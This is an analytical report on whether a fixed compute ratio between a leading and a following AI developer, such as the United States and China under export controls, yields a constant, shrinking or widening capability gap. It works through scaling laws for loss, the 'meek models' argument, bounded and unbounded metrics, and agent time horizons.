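# Whether a constant compute ratio yields a constant, shrinking or widening AI capability gap

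## The question and its terms

Building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems takes a great deal of computation, and a developer with more chips can do more of it. Researchers use "compute" to mean either the computing operations that train or run an AI system or the chips that supply them. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, to keep China's AI compute well below America's.

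People who agree on the size of the difference in compute disagree on how much it affects capability. The AI Frontiers commentary *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (July 2025) concluded that the controls had given the United States a commanding position in AI hardware, but that Chinese models did not trail American ones significantly on standard tests. Epoch AI, in the essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), treated compute as the main factor in who can compete at the top, and doubted that a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' compute could make up the difference through efficiency. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), argued that even a company whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage in capability.

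The compute ratio, R, is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. If R stays at ten while both sides' compute grows, the leader's capability advantage might stay the same, shrink or grow, depending on how capability rises with compute and how one measures capability.

### Compute and measures of capability

A modern language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them step by step until the network predicts text well, and the number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. Epoch AI estimates it at about 4 × 10^24 operations for R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and, more speculatively, at about 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. The compute ratio R between these two models is therefore about ten.

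Running a finished model, which is called inference, also takes compute, and the amount rises with the number of users and the length of the reasoning each answer needs. Developers also use compute for experiments to find out which ideas deserve a large training run. According to Epoch AI, these experiments account for most of the compute spending at AI laboratories. A developer short of chips therefore runs fewer experiments, trains smaller models and serves fewer people.

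The frontier is the set of most capable models in existence at a given date. Measuring how far a follower is behind it requires a metric. The metric closest to the training process is loss, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. More compute can remove only part of that error, called the reducible loss. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, usually scored from 0 to 100%. It is a bounded metric because its score has a ceiling. A capability index uses statistical estimation to combine many benchmarks into one score per model. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) reserve "performance" for hard measures such as loss and use "capabilities" for the problems a model can solve in the real world, which are more difficult to quantify. This distinction matters because the meaning of a capability gap measured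 in points depends on the scale used.

Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by these efficiency gains. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic progress alone multiplies effective compute by 2.8 every year. (They start from dollars, so their version of effective compute also includes cheaper hardware.) If both sides adopt the same methods at the same time, the multiplier cancels and R does not change. If a method helps the follower more than the leader, the ratio of effective compute falls below the ratio of physical compute.

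Distillation is the main candidate for such a method. It means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so it mainly helps whoever is behind. Epoch AI reports that a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, scored 92.8% on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, against R1's 97.3%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 49.1% against 71.5%. The size of the gap between the two models therefore depends heavily on the benchmark. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If distillation reduced the gap threefold, the effective ratio would be a little over three.

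### The controls of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, announced the restrictions on 7 October 2022. Under its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), exporters need a licence to send China advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, goods bound for a Chinese supercomputer, or equipment for making advanced chips. Most applications for the chips themselves face a presumption of refusal. The rules also cover some foreign-made products and limit the help that American citizens and companies may give to advanced Chinese chip factories. For processors, the bureau's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), defines these as factories working at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. To justify the rules, the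 bureau wrote that China was using such computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens, and had announced its intent to lead the world in AI by 2030. When the bureau revised the rules a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it made the connection to AI more explicit, writing that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons. AI Frontiers attributes this to officials' growing attention to scaling laws, the observed regularity that larger training runs produce more capable models. The US government has changed the rules several times since.

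Sullivan had set a broader goal three weeks before the announcement, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the older policy was to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of competitors, but the United States must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the bureau linked the new rules to that phrase at a public briefing on 13 October.

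Sullivan discussed a lead in chips, while the bureau discussed military uses it wanted to prevent. Neither quantified how much a chip shortage reduces the capabilities of Chinese AI systems.

### A fixed ratio is a fixed distance

On a graph with capability on the vertical axis and compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, a fixed compute ratio is a fixed horizontal distance. If each step to the right multiplies compute by ten, a leader with ten times the follower's compute is one step ahead, whether the two have 10 units and 1 or 10,000 and 1,000. As both grow, they move along the curve one step apart, and the capability gap is how much the curve rises over that step.

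In symbols, let x be the logarithm of the follower's compute and f(x) the capability it yields. The leader sits at x + log R, so

gap = f(x + log R) − f(x).

With R fixed, the gap changes at the rate f′(x + log R) − f′(x) as x grows, which is the curve's slope at the leader's position minus its slope at the follower's. If the curve is a straight line, the two slopes are equal and the gap stays constant. If the curve flattens, the leader's slope is smaller and the gap shrinks. If it steepens, the leader's slope is larger and the gap widens. The scores in the table are invented to show the arithmetic.

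| Curve against log compute | Score at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units | Gap at R = 10 as both grow | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (log-linear returns) | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10, 10, 10 | stays constant |
| Flattening | 10, 18, 22, 24 | 8, 4, 2 | shrinks |
| Steepening (convex returns) | 10, 12, 16, 24 | 2, 4, 8 | widens |

Contrary to a common argument, diminishing returns to compute do not by themselves make the leader's advantage fade. Every row of the table has diminishing returns in the ordinary sense. In the steepening row, the first 9 extra units of compute add 2 points, the next 90 add 4 and the next 900 add 8, so each additional point takes more and more compute while the gap doubles at every step. For a fixed compute ratio to matter less and less, returns have to diminish faster than logarithmically. This threshold gives a precise meaning to "quickly" in Pilz and colleagues' claim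 that leaders lose their advantage if returns diminish "quickly".

All three rows have examples among real metrics. Loss flattens towards a floor, and a percentage score has to flatten as it nears 100. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the straight line in *Three Observations* (2025), where he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Taken literally, this means that a tenfold ratio is always worth the same number of points on whatever scale of intelligence he has in mind. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a capability index is also roughly linear in the logarithm of compute. An example of the steepening case is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Analyses that Fogelson and colleagues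 review find that it grows as a power of training compute, so it curves upwards when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

The gap can also be measured as a lag, the time the follower needs to reach a level the leader has already reached. If both sides share the same methods and multiply their effective compute by a factor g each year, the lag is log R divided by log g years, whatever the shape of the curve. Gundlach and colleagues use a fivefold yearly growth in training compute, from data for 2010 to 2022, which together with their 2.8-fold algorithmic progress gives g = 14. A tenfold ratio then means a lag of about ten and a half months in every row of the table. Slower growth lengthens the lag. Two analysts comparing the same pair of countries can therefore both be correct when one reports a steady lag in months and the other a widening gap in points.

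### Constant, growing and actual ratios

So far R has been constant by assumption, but much of the literature studies a ratio that grows. In the model of Gundlach and colleagues, the follower trains on a fixed budget of $1,000 while the leader multiplies its investment by about 3.57 every year, so R is 3.57 after one year and about 580 after five. The gap in loss rises for some years but then falls towards zero, because the loss curve flattens so strongly. Fogelson and colleagues, whose group includes all three people who wrote the earlier paper, keep the exponentially growing ratio and show that the conclusion depends on the metric. The follower eventually catches up on any metric that has a ceiling and never falls as compute rises, but it never catches up on a log-linear metric.

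Results of this kind carry over to a constant ratio in one direction only. If the gap vanishes even while R grows without limit, it must also vanish at R = 10, since a leader with a fixed tenfold advantage soon has less compute than the leader in the model. But a gap that widens while the ratio grows is not evidence that it would widen at a constant ratio. On the straight line in the table, where each tenfold increase adds 10 points, a ratio that grows 3.57-fold a year adds about 5.5 points to the lead every year, while a constant ratio adds none.

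Whether the actual compute ratio between the United States and China is constant depends on what is counted and how. Published comparisons range from about threefold, for national stocks of AI chips, to more than tenfold, for the spending of particular companies. Epoch AI weakly guesses that the overall compute gap has not changed much over time, and that the gap on its capability index has held steady for that reason, though American data-centre construction could now widen both. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), rejects national totals as the measure. It argues that the contest depends on whether China can gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the largest American training runs. A country can be far behind in total compute but level in its largest training run, so the ratio of total compute and the ratio of largest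 runs can change differently over time.

The ratio of effective compute can also grow while the ratio of physical compute stays constant. The rule about curves assumes that leader and follower are on the same curve, but a leader with better models and more chips to run them on can use them in its own research and improve its algorithms faster than the follower does ("research feedback" in this report). Epoch AI calls the gains so far "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expects that to change within a few years. If it does, the capability gap could widen even though the compute ratio stays constant.

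### Smooth capability, sudden consequences

The curve does not show the consequences of a given level of capability. According to the threshold view, these can jump at some level even where capability rises smoothly. In the straight-line example, suppose that a certain kind of cyberattack becomes possible at a score of 35. When the leader is at 20 and the follower at 10, neither can carry it out. At 40 and 30, only the leader can. At 50 and 40, both can. The gap is 10 points throughout, but it matters far more while only the leader can carry out the attack.

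An older and stronger claim is that abilities themselves appear abruptly as compute grows. Pilz and colleagues mention three-digit addition as an example, but concede in a footnote that most such thresholds are gradual, with rapid but continuous improvement. The threshold view requires only that, for some use, a model that is almost good enough has little value, even if abilities improve gradually. Early language models, for example, could not keep a sentence coherent and so could not power a chatbot.

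If the threshold is a fixed capability level, a developer with less compute reaches it later. Fogelson and colleagues apply this to dangerous uses, such as guiding a novice through steps towards a biological weapon, where most of the harm may come once a model reaches the threshold and further improvements may add little. Only the leader has the capability during the lag, which is ten and a half months at R = 10 under the growth rates above.

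Contests between rivals differ because success depends on the opponent's level, which changes over time. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where a slight speed advantage lets one trader exploit tiny inefficiencies before the others. In such a contest, the leader can still take most of the winnings even if the gap shrinks for years on every benchmark, as long as some gap remains.

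## What scaling-law theory implies for a fixed compute ratio

Of the curves that connect compute to a metric, researchers have measured the one for loss most thoroughly. They describe it with a scaling law:

loss = irreducible loss + A × C^(−α)

C is the number of operations in the training run. The irreducible loss is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no predictor can always be right about how a sentence will continue. The other part, A × C^(−α), is the reducible loss. A sets its scale, and α sets how fast it falls as compute grows.

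Loss is usually measured in nats per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with a loss of L nats typically gives the actual next token a probability of e^(−L), so a loss of 1.7 nats corresponds to a probability of about 18%.

### Where the law comes from

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power of model size, of the amount of training text and of compute. Their formula for compute was loss = (constant / C)^0.057, with no term for irreducible loss. They saw no flattening in their data but wrote that loss must eventually level off because natural language is partly unpredictable. They estimated that this would happen at about 10^24 operations and a loss of about 1.7 nats, though they warned that both figures were highly uncertain. Their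 formulas favoured spending extra compute mainly on larger models, so the amount of training text grew slowly, and at that point the loss predicted from compute fell below what that amount of text could support.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the irreducible part. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the formula

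loss = E + a/N^p + b/D^q,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the entropy of text, meaning its inherent unpredictability. The term with N is the penalty for a model of limited size. The term with D is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text. Their fit gave E = 1.69, p = 0.34 and q = 0.28.

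Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a given compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text. For each budget, one split gives the lowest loss. Along these best splits, both penalties shrink in proportion to C^(−pq/(p+q)), where the exponent is about −0.155, so the law can be written in terms of compute alone.

The law therefore describes developers who divide their compute well. Hoffmann and colleagues showed how much a poor division can reduce performance. Their model Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the training text. It scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects. So two developers can differ in capability even at R = 1. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that some developers now deliberately train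 a small model on far more text than the rule recommends, because a small model is cheap to run.

### Why loss is not log-linear

With α = 0.155, each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining reducible loss. The amount removed therefore keeps falling, so the loss gap at a fixed compute ratio shrinks as compute grows. A power law is a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic and only the reducible loss is plotted. People often describe loss as improving "log-linearly" with compute, which would instead mean a constant gap.

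Gundlach and colleagues use the constants A = 1,070, α = 0.155 and an irreducible loss of 1.7. With these values, going from 10^23 to 10^24 operations lowers the loss by 0.087 nats, the next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.061 and the one after that by 0.043. A straight line relating loss to the logarithm of compute is therefore a tolerable approximation over a single tenfold increase, but a poor one over the range that separates models a few years apart.

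Total loss bends on a log-log plot because it approaches a floor. Hoffmann and colleagues saw such a bend in their data, where projections from very small models differed from those from larger ones. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that a fit without the floor can easily understate the exponent by more than a factor of two.

### The loss gap when R is constant

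Suppose the leader trains with C operations and the follower with C/R. The follower's reducible loss is then

A × (C/R)^(−α) = R^α × A × C^(−α),

or R^α times the leader's. This multiplier does not depend on C, so it is the same at every scale. For R = 10 and α = 0.155 it is 1.43, which means that the follower always has 43% more reducible loss than the leader. The absolute difference is

loss gap = (R^α − 1) × A × C^(−α),

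and it shrinks as C grows. The irreducible loss cancels out. With the constants of Gundlach and colleagues and R = 10, the figures in nats are:

| Leader's training compute (operations) | Leader's reducible loss | Follower's reducible loss | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.204 | 0.291 | 0.087 |
| 10^26 | 0.100 | 0.143 | 0.043 |
| 10^28 | 0.049 | 0.070 | 0.021 |

The gap halves whenever both sides multiply their compute by about 90, the same factor that Fogelson and colleagues give for halving a model's error rate. If both sides' effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as the growth rates in the previous section imply, the gap halves about every 1.7 years. At 10^24 operations, the leader's model typically gives the correct next token a probability about 9% higher than the follower's does. At 10^28, the probability is about 2% higher.

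The loss gap grows with R, but more slowly than R itself. At R = 100 the multiplier is 2.04, so a hundredfold compute advantage only halves the reducible loss. At R = 3, near the low end of published comparisons between the United States and China, the multiplier is 1.19. With the leader at 10^24 operations, the loss gap is 0.038 nats at R = 3, compared with 0.087 at R = 10. Reducing the ratio from ten to three therefore narrows the gap slightly more than increasing both sides' compute 90-fold would.

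### How much depends on the constants

The absolute gap shrinks for any positive α, but how fast depends heavily on α. Although Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.057 gives a multiplier of only 1.14 at R = 10, their formula has no floor, so the multiplier applies to the whole loss. An extra 14% of the whole loss is more than an extra 43% of the small reducible part, and it shrinks more slowly.

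At the other end is a refit of the Chinchilla data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a figure in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding of the published exponents had made matters worse. The new fit has an irreducible loss of 1.82 and implies α = 0.178. The three sets of constants give these loss gaps at R = 10:

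| Source of constants | α | Follower's multiplier | Gap with leader at 10^24 | At 10^26 | At 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (no floor) | 0.057 | 1.14 (total loss) | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 0.155 | 1.43 (reducible loss) | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.021 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | 1.51 (reducible loss) | 0.072 | 0.032 | 0.014 |

Kaplan and colleagues used different text and counted operations differently, so only the trend in their row can be compared with the other rows. That trend is also the least credible. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, simulated training runs from the Chinchilla formula, but only for models as small as Kaplan and colleagues' were. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers and fitted a curve without a floor. The resulting exponents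 were 0.066 and 0.069, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.057. The low exponent therefore seems to come largely from the small models, the method of counting and the missing floor. All three gaps in the row also lie at or beyond the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected their formula to fail. At 10^28 operations, the formula gives a total loss of about 0.9 nats, roughly half the irreducible loss in the later fits.

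The later fits disagree on the irreducible loss by 0.12 nats, which is more than the gap between leader and follower at 10^24 operations. This makes estimates of how much reducible loss remains for the largest models uncertain. It does not directly affect the gap, because the irreducible loss cancels out when one model's loss is subtracted from the other's.

Revisions since 2025 have mostly challenged the formula that predicts loss from model size (N) and data (D), not the law relating loss to compute. In one test, the formula proposed in *Skaling* (2026) had about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's error on the most distant predictions, though in another the two were nearly equal. Barkeshli and colleagues recommend abandoning the Chinchilla formula because it often fits significantly worse than the alternatives, but they still describe the best loss at each level of compute as a floor plus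 a power law. They also trained small networks to predict random walks on random graphs, which are sequences with no power-law pattern. Loss still fell as a power law in model size and data, so this regularity does not seem to depend on a peculiarity of human language.

Better methods don't necessarily change the multiplier either. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) cites studies in which most proposed techniques lowered the loss but left the exponent unchanged. If both developers adopt such a technique, R^α stays the same. The derivation above would no longer apply if only one of them found a method with a higher exponent, because their losses would then follow different scaling curves.

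The best evidence that the law can predict much larger training runs comes from OpenAI's GPT-4. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts that OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of computer code. The figures for 10^28 operations require a much larger extrapolation, since the largest budget in Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget experiments was 3 × 10^21 operations, less than a millionth as much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model because its slope can change from one regime to another. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 scaling-law papers, found that choices about training and curve fitting may lead to significantly different conclusions. The direction of the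 result, a shrinking loss gap at a fixed ratio, is much more reliable than any of the values at 10^28.

### The "meek models" argument

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues apply the law to the growing ratio from the previous section, in which only the leader's spending rises. Both sides start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations. The follower's effective compute still grows 3.92-fold a year, because hardware supplies 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold. The leader's grows 14-fold. If C₀ is the initial compute, the loss gap after t years is

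gap(t) = A × (3.92^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α).

With the constants above, the gap peaks at about 0.20 nats after 3.3 years. It then falls to 0.18 after five years, 0.09 after ten and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year the leader is using about 340,000 times as much compute as the follower.

The gap closes because it can never exceed the follower's reducible loss, which shared progress keeps reducing no matter how much the leader spends. Even a leader with unlimited compute could only bring its own reducible loss down to zero. In the tenth year, the leader has 0.01 nats of reducible loss left and the follower has 0.10, so the gap is 0.09 nats, nearly all of the follower's reducible loss.

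Diminishing returns alone would not produce this convergence. Without improvement in hardware or algorithms, the follower would keep its initial reducible loss of 0.85 nats, and the gap would grow towards that figure as the leader spent more. The argument therefore holds only if the follower receives new methods as quickly as the leader and gains as much from them at a small scale as the leader does at a large one.

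To find the peak, Gundlach and colleagues set the gap's rate of change to zero, which gives

t(peak) = ln[ln(g_h × g_alg × g_i) / ln(g_h × g_alg)] / (α × ln g_i),

where g_h = 1.4 is the yearly growth factor for hardware, g_alg = 2.8 the one for algorithms and g_i = 3.57 the one for the leader's investment. (They call the peak an "inflection".) The initial budget does not appear in the formula, because time runs from the date when that budget was enough for a state-of-the-art model. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for an estimated $25,000 to $50,000. Against a follower that has kept to a budget of that size ever since, the leader's advantage should have peaked in the early to mid 2020s. The date is sensitive to α: with 0.057 in place of 0.155, the paper puts the peak at about ten years.

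At a constant compute ratio, the loss gap shrinks from the beginning, as in the table for R = 10. The meek-models curve rises only because R grows, so its peak and the date of that peak don't apply when R is constant. The eventual convergence still applies, for the reason given in the previous section.

Gundlach and colleagues also looked for the pattern in real models. They compared the best available models with the best ones priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, using MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The scores converged strongly, but this comparison is between budgets for running models, and a user can run a model that someone else paid to train. To compare training budgets, they used the number of parameters as a rough substitute for compute, because they had no compute estimates. By that measure the gap appeared constant or growing, and they called the data "inconclusive".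 Their theory predicted that the gap for models with 7 billion parameters would peak around 2027, but the largest gap they observed on MMLU-Pro was in 2023–2024. The prediction of convergence between training budgets therefore rests on the scaling law and the assumed growth rates, with little direct support from released models.

The paper also names two exceptions. The first is training with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, or with synthetic data, which models generate. The theory assumes that all developers train their models to imitate the same fixed body of human text, and these methods can teach skills that are not in that text. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their theory applies to them. This exception is large because reinforcement learning is central to reasoning models such as o1 and R1. The second exception is competition,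 where a slightly better player can win far more often, although Gundlach and colleagues add that diminishing returns may reappear as the players approach perfect play.

### Loss is not capability

Even if the scaling law held exactly at every scale, a smaller gap in loss might not mean a smaller gap in what models can do. Fogelson and colleagues point out that loss has an information-theoretic meaning and does not directly describe performance on any real task. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that most capabilities improve steadily as loss falls, and they offer two arguments for using loss as a proxy for capability.

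One of these arguments converts loss into benchmark scores using an S-shaped curve fitted to models' MMLU scores and estimated losses. When the curve was applied to the leader and the follower, the gap in scores was small at first, became large and finally closed. The leader's advantage lasted longer when a task required several correct answers in a row. But an S-shaped curve has a ceiling, so the convergence is partly a result of choosing that curve.

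In the other argument, Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. This amount is inversely proportional to the loss gap. With a 5% chance of error and R = 10, their formula gives about 30 tokens when the leader has 10^24 operations, 62 at 10^26 and 126 at 10^28. They take this increase as a sign that the models become harder to distinguish. But 126 tokens is only about a paragraph, so by their measure a tenfold compute ratio would still leave an easily detectable difference after both sides had multiplied their compute by 10,000.

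A small average loss gap can also hide a large gap on a few tokens. Suppose the gap of 0.021 nats came entirely from one token in every hundred, with the two models equal on the rest. On those tokens, the leader would typically give the correct token about eight times the probability that the follower gave it. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using elementary arithmetic as an example. Very few tokens in a body of text depend on arithmetic, but a model has to learn its rules to predict them.

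Kaplan and colleagues raised the same concern in 2020, warning that smooth improvements in loss may hide qualitative changes in capability. They also suggested that the distance from the floor could be a more meaningful measure than loss, since even a small decrease in that distance might bring a significant improvement. If proportional decreases in the distance matter most, the scaling law implies that a fixed compute ratio gives the leader the same proportional advantage at every scale. At R = 10, the follower is always 43% further from the floor than the leader.

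## How the choice of metric decides whether a gap grows

When a leader and a follower scale up at a fixed compute ratio, the difference between their losses shrinks, but the follower's reducible loss stays 43% above the leader's. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson and colleagues argue that whether a gap appears to close or widen may depend on the choice of metric rather than on the models. Researchers usually choose a benchmark because it ranks models correctly, but that doesn't guarantee that a ten-point gap reflects the same difference in capability at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

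### One pair of developers on six metrics

A hypothetical example shows how much the answer can depend on the metric. Suppose that AI agents, models that carry out tasks in a series of steps, have a small chance of failing each step, and that this chance falls with compute as fast as reducible loss does. Fogelson and colleagues give a reason to expect this. A model with reducible loss L produces the right token with probability roughly e^(−L), so it gets an answer of T tokens right with probability e^(−LT). When L is small, the chance of an error is about L × T, which is proportional to the reducible loss.

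At R = 10 and α = 0.155, the follower makes 1.43 times as many errors per step as the leader. If the leader's error rate starts at 1%, the follower's starts at 1.43%. If both then multiply their compute by 100, the rates fall to 0.49% and 0.70%.

Assume, finally, that steps fail independently of one another and that a single failure ruins the task. A model with error rate ε then completes a task of n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and solving for n gives the longest task that the model completes at that rate:

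n = ln s / ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/s) / ε.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this formula to show that small gains in accuracy per step can produce large gains in task length. For a 50% success rate, the task length n is about 0.69/ε, where ε is the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

| Metric | Leader and follower at first | Gap | After both scale 100-fold | Gap |
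|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error per step | 1.00%, 1.43% | 0.43 points | 0.49%, 0.70% | 0.21 points |
| Follower's errors per leader's error | 1.43 | – | 1.43 | – |
| Nines of reliability per step (99% = 2, 99.9% = 3) | 2.000, 1.845 | 0.155 | 2.310, 2.155 | 0.155 |
| Success on a 20-step task | 81.8%, 75.0% | about 7 points | 90.6%, 86.9% | about 4 points |
| Success on a 200-step task | 13.4%, 5.6% | about 8 points | 37.5%, 24.5% | about 13 points |
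| 50% horizon | 69 steps, 48 steps | 21 steps | 141 steps, 99 steps | 42 steps |

On the 20-step task the gap shrinks because both models are close to 100% and have little left to gain. On the 200-step task the gap widens at first, because both start near zero and the leader improves sooner. Under these assumptions, the gap on a long task of any length peaks at about 13 points, when the leader completes 44% of attempts and the follower 30%, and then shrinks. The difference between their horizons keeps growing, roughly doubling with each 100-fold increase in compute, while the leader's horizon remains 1.43 times the follower's.

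### Where the dividing line falls

Fogelson and colleagues classify metrics by what happens when the leader's compute grows exponentially faster than the follower's. They call a metric "meek" if the gap eventually vanishes whatever the two growth rates, and "mighty" if it does not. Any metric with a ceiling is meek, provided that it never falls as compute rises, because both developers climb towards the same highest value. A metric without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The proof also rules out metrics whose growth against log log C keeps speeding up and slowing down.)

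If the leader's and the follower's compute both grow exponentially but at different rates, the gap between them settles at a constant on a metric equal to log log C, where C is compute. At the growth rates in the meek-models argument, the leader's compute after t years is 14^t times its starting value and the follower's is 3.92^t times. The natural logarithms of their compute therefore grow by 2.64 and 1.37 a year. The starting values matter less and less over time, so the leader's logarithm approaches 1.93 times the follower's. Taking the logarithm again turns this ratio into a difference of about 0.66. Few practical metrics grow as slowly as log log C, which rises by only about 4% between 10^24 and 10^28 operations.

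When the ratio of two developers' compute is constant, they stay the same distance apart on a logarithmic compute axis. The gap between them on a given metric therefore stays constant if the metric rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, widens if it curves upward, and shrinks if it levels off.

| How the metric grows with compute | Gap at constant R | Gap when R grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
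| Towards a ceiling | vanishes | vanishes |
| As log log C | vanishes | settles at a constant |
| As the square root of log C | vanishes | grows without limit |
| As log C | stays constant | grows without limit |
| As a power of C | grows without limit | grows without limit |

The table shows the long run, but a gap on a bounded metric can widen for years before it closes, as it does on the 200-step task.

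### Bounded metrics and their unbounded counterparts

Many bounded metrics are closely related to one with no upper limit, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same capability. In board games, for example, the Bradley–Terry model gives each player a strength, and a player's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. The Elo rating used in chess is the logarithm of that strength, rescaled. Fogelson and colleagues review studies of Hex, Connect Four and other games in which strength grows as a power of training compute.

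Suppose strength grows as the square root of compute. At R = 10, the leader is then 3.2 times as strong as the follower at any scale and wins 76% of their games. Against a fixed opponent, however, their win rates converge. If the follower starts level with that opponent, it wins 50% of its games and the leader wins 76%. Once both developers have 10,000 times as much compute, the follower wins 99.0% and the leader 99.7%. In chess, for example, any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans gains nothing from a larger computer.

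Likewise, at a fixed compute ratio the gap in error rates shrinks, but the leader's advantage in nines stays constant at α × log₁₀ R, which is 0.155 in the example.

Success rates on tasks of a fixed length cannot exceed 100%, but time horizons have no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues derive both from a single trend, in which the frontier's 50% horizon doubles every seven months. A follower with a constant budget moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. With their constants, the frontier's horizon is about 37 hours in early 2028 and the follower's is 2.6 hours. The frontier's success rate on four-hour tasks is then 47 points higher. Five years later, the follower is within 8 points of the frontier on those tasks, but its horizon is 67 hours and the frontier's is about 14,000. They describe the figures as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

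The compute ratio grows throughout that illustration. If the ratio is constant and the horizon grows as a power of effective compute, the leader's horizon stays a fixed multiple of the follower's. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive such a power law from the steady exponential growth of both horizons and research compute between 2019 and 2025. They also tested it on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share training methods but differ in compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks. They don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and the curve levelled off somewhat at the top.

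Metrics can also disagree about the gap between released models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) fitted trends to Chinese and American models on two indexes. On Artificial Analysis's index, which runs from 0 to 100, the trends cross in late 2027 and Chinese models then lead. On Epoch AI's capability index, which has no ceiling, they never cross. The ceiling alone cannot explain the difference, because if both groups followed the same curve, the one with less compute would approach the leader without overtaking it. After removing the ceiling mathematically, scaling01 still found faster peak progress at two Chinese laboratories. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, so the choice of tasks may matter as much as the scale.

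How a metric responds to compute also depends on whether the compute is used for training or inference. According to Fogelson and colleagues, game-playing strength eventually levels off as a trained system gets more inference compute, and the time horizon has shown sharply diminishing returns to it so far. The gap from a tenfold advantage in inference compute per task can therefore shrink on metrics where the gap from a tenfold advantage in training compute lasts. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how the gap in income changes when a developer uses the extra compute to do more tasks instead.

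### If steps are not independent

The step-error formula assumes that the risk of failure is the same at every step and agents never repair a mistake. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same assumptions to data from METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons, using minutes of human working time instead of steps. If the risk per minute is constant, an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks, and its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts the 80% horizon at between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizon. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than it would if the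 risk were constant. Ord later withdrew his hypothesis and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk declines during a task.

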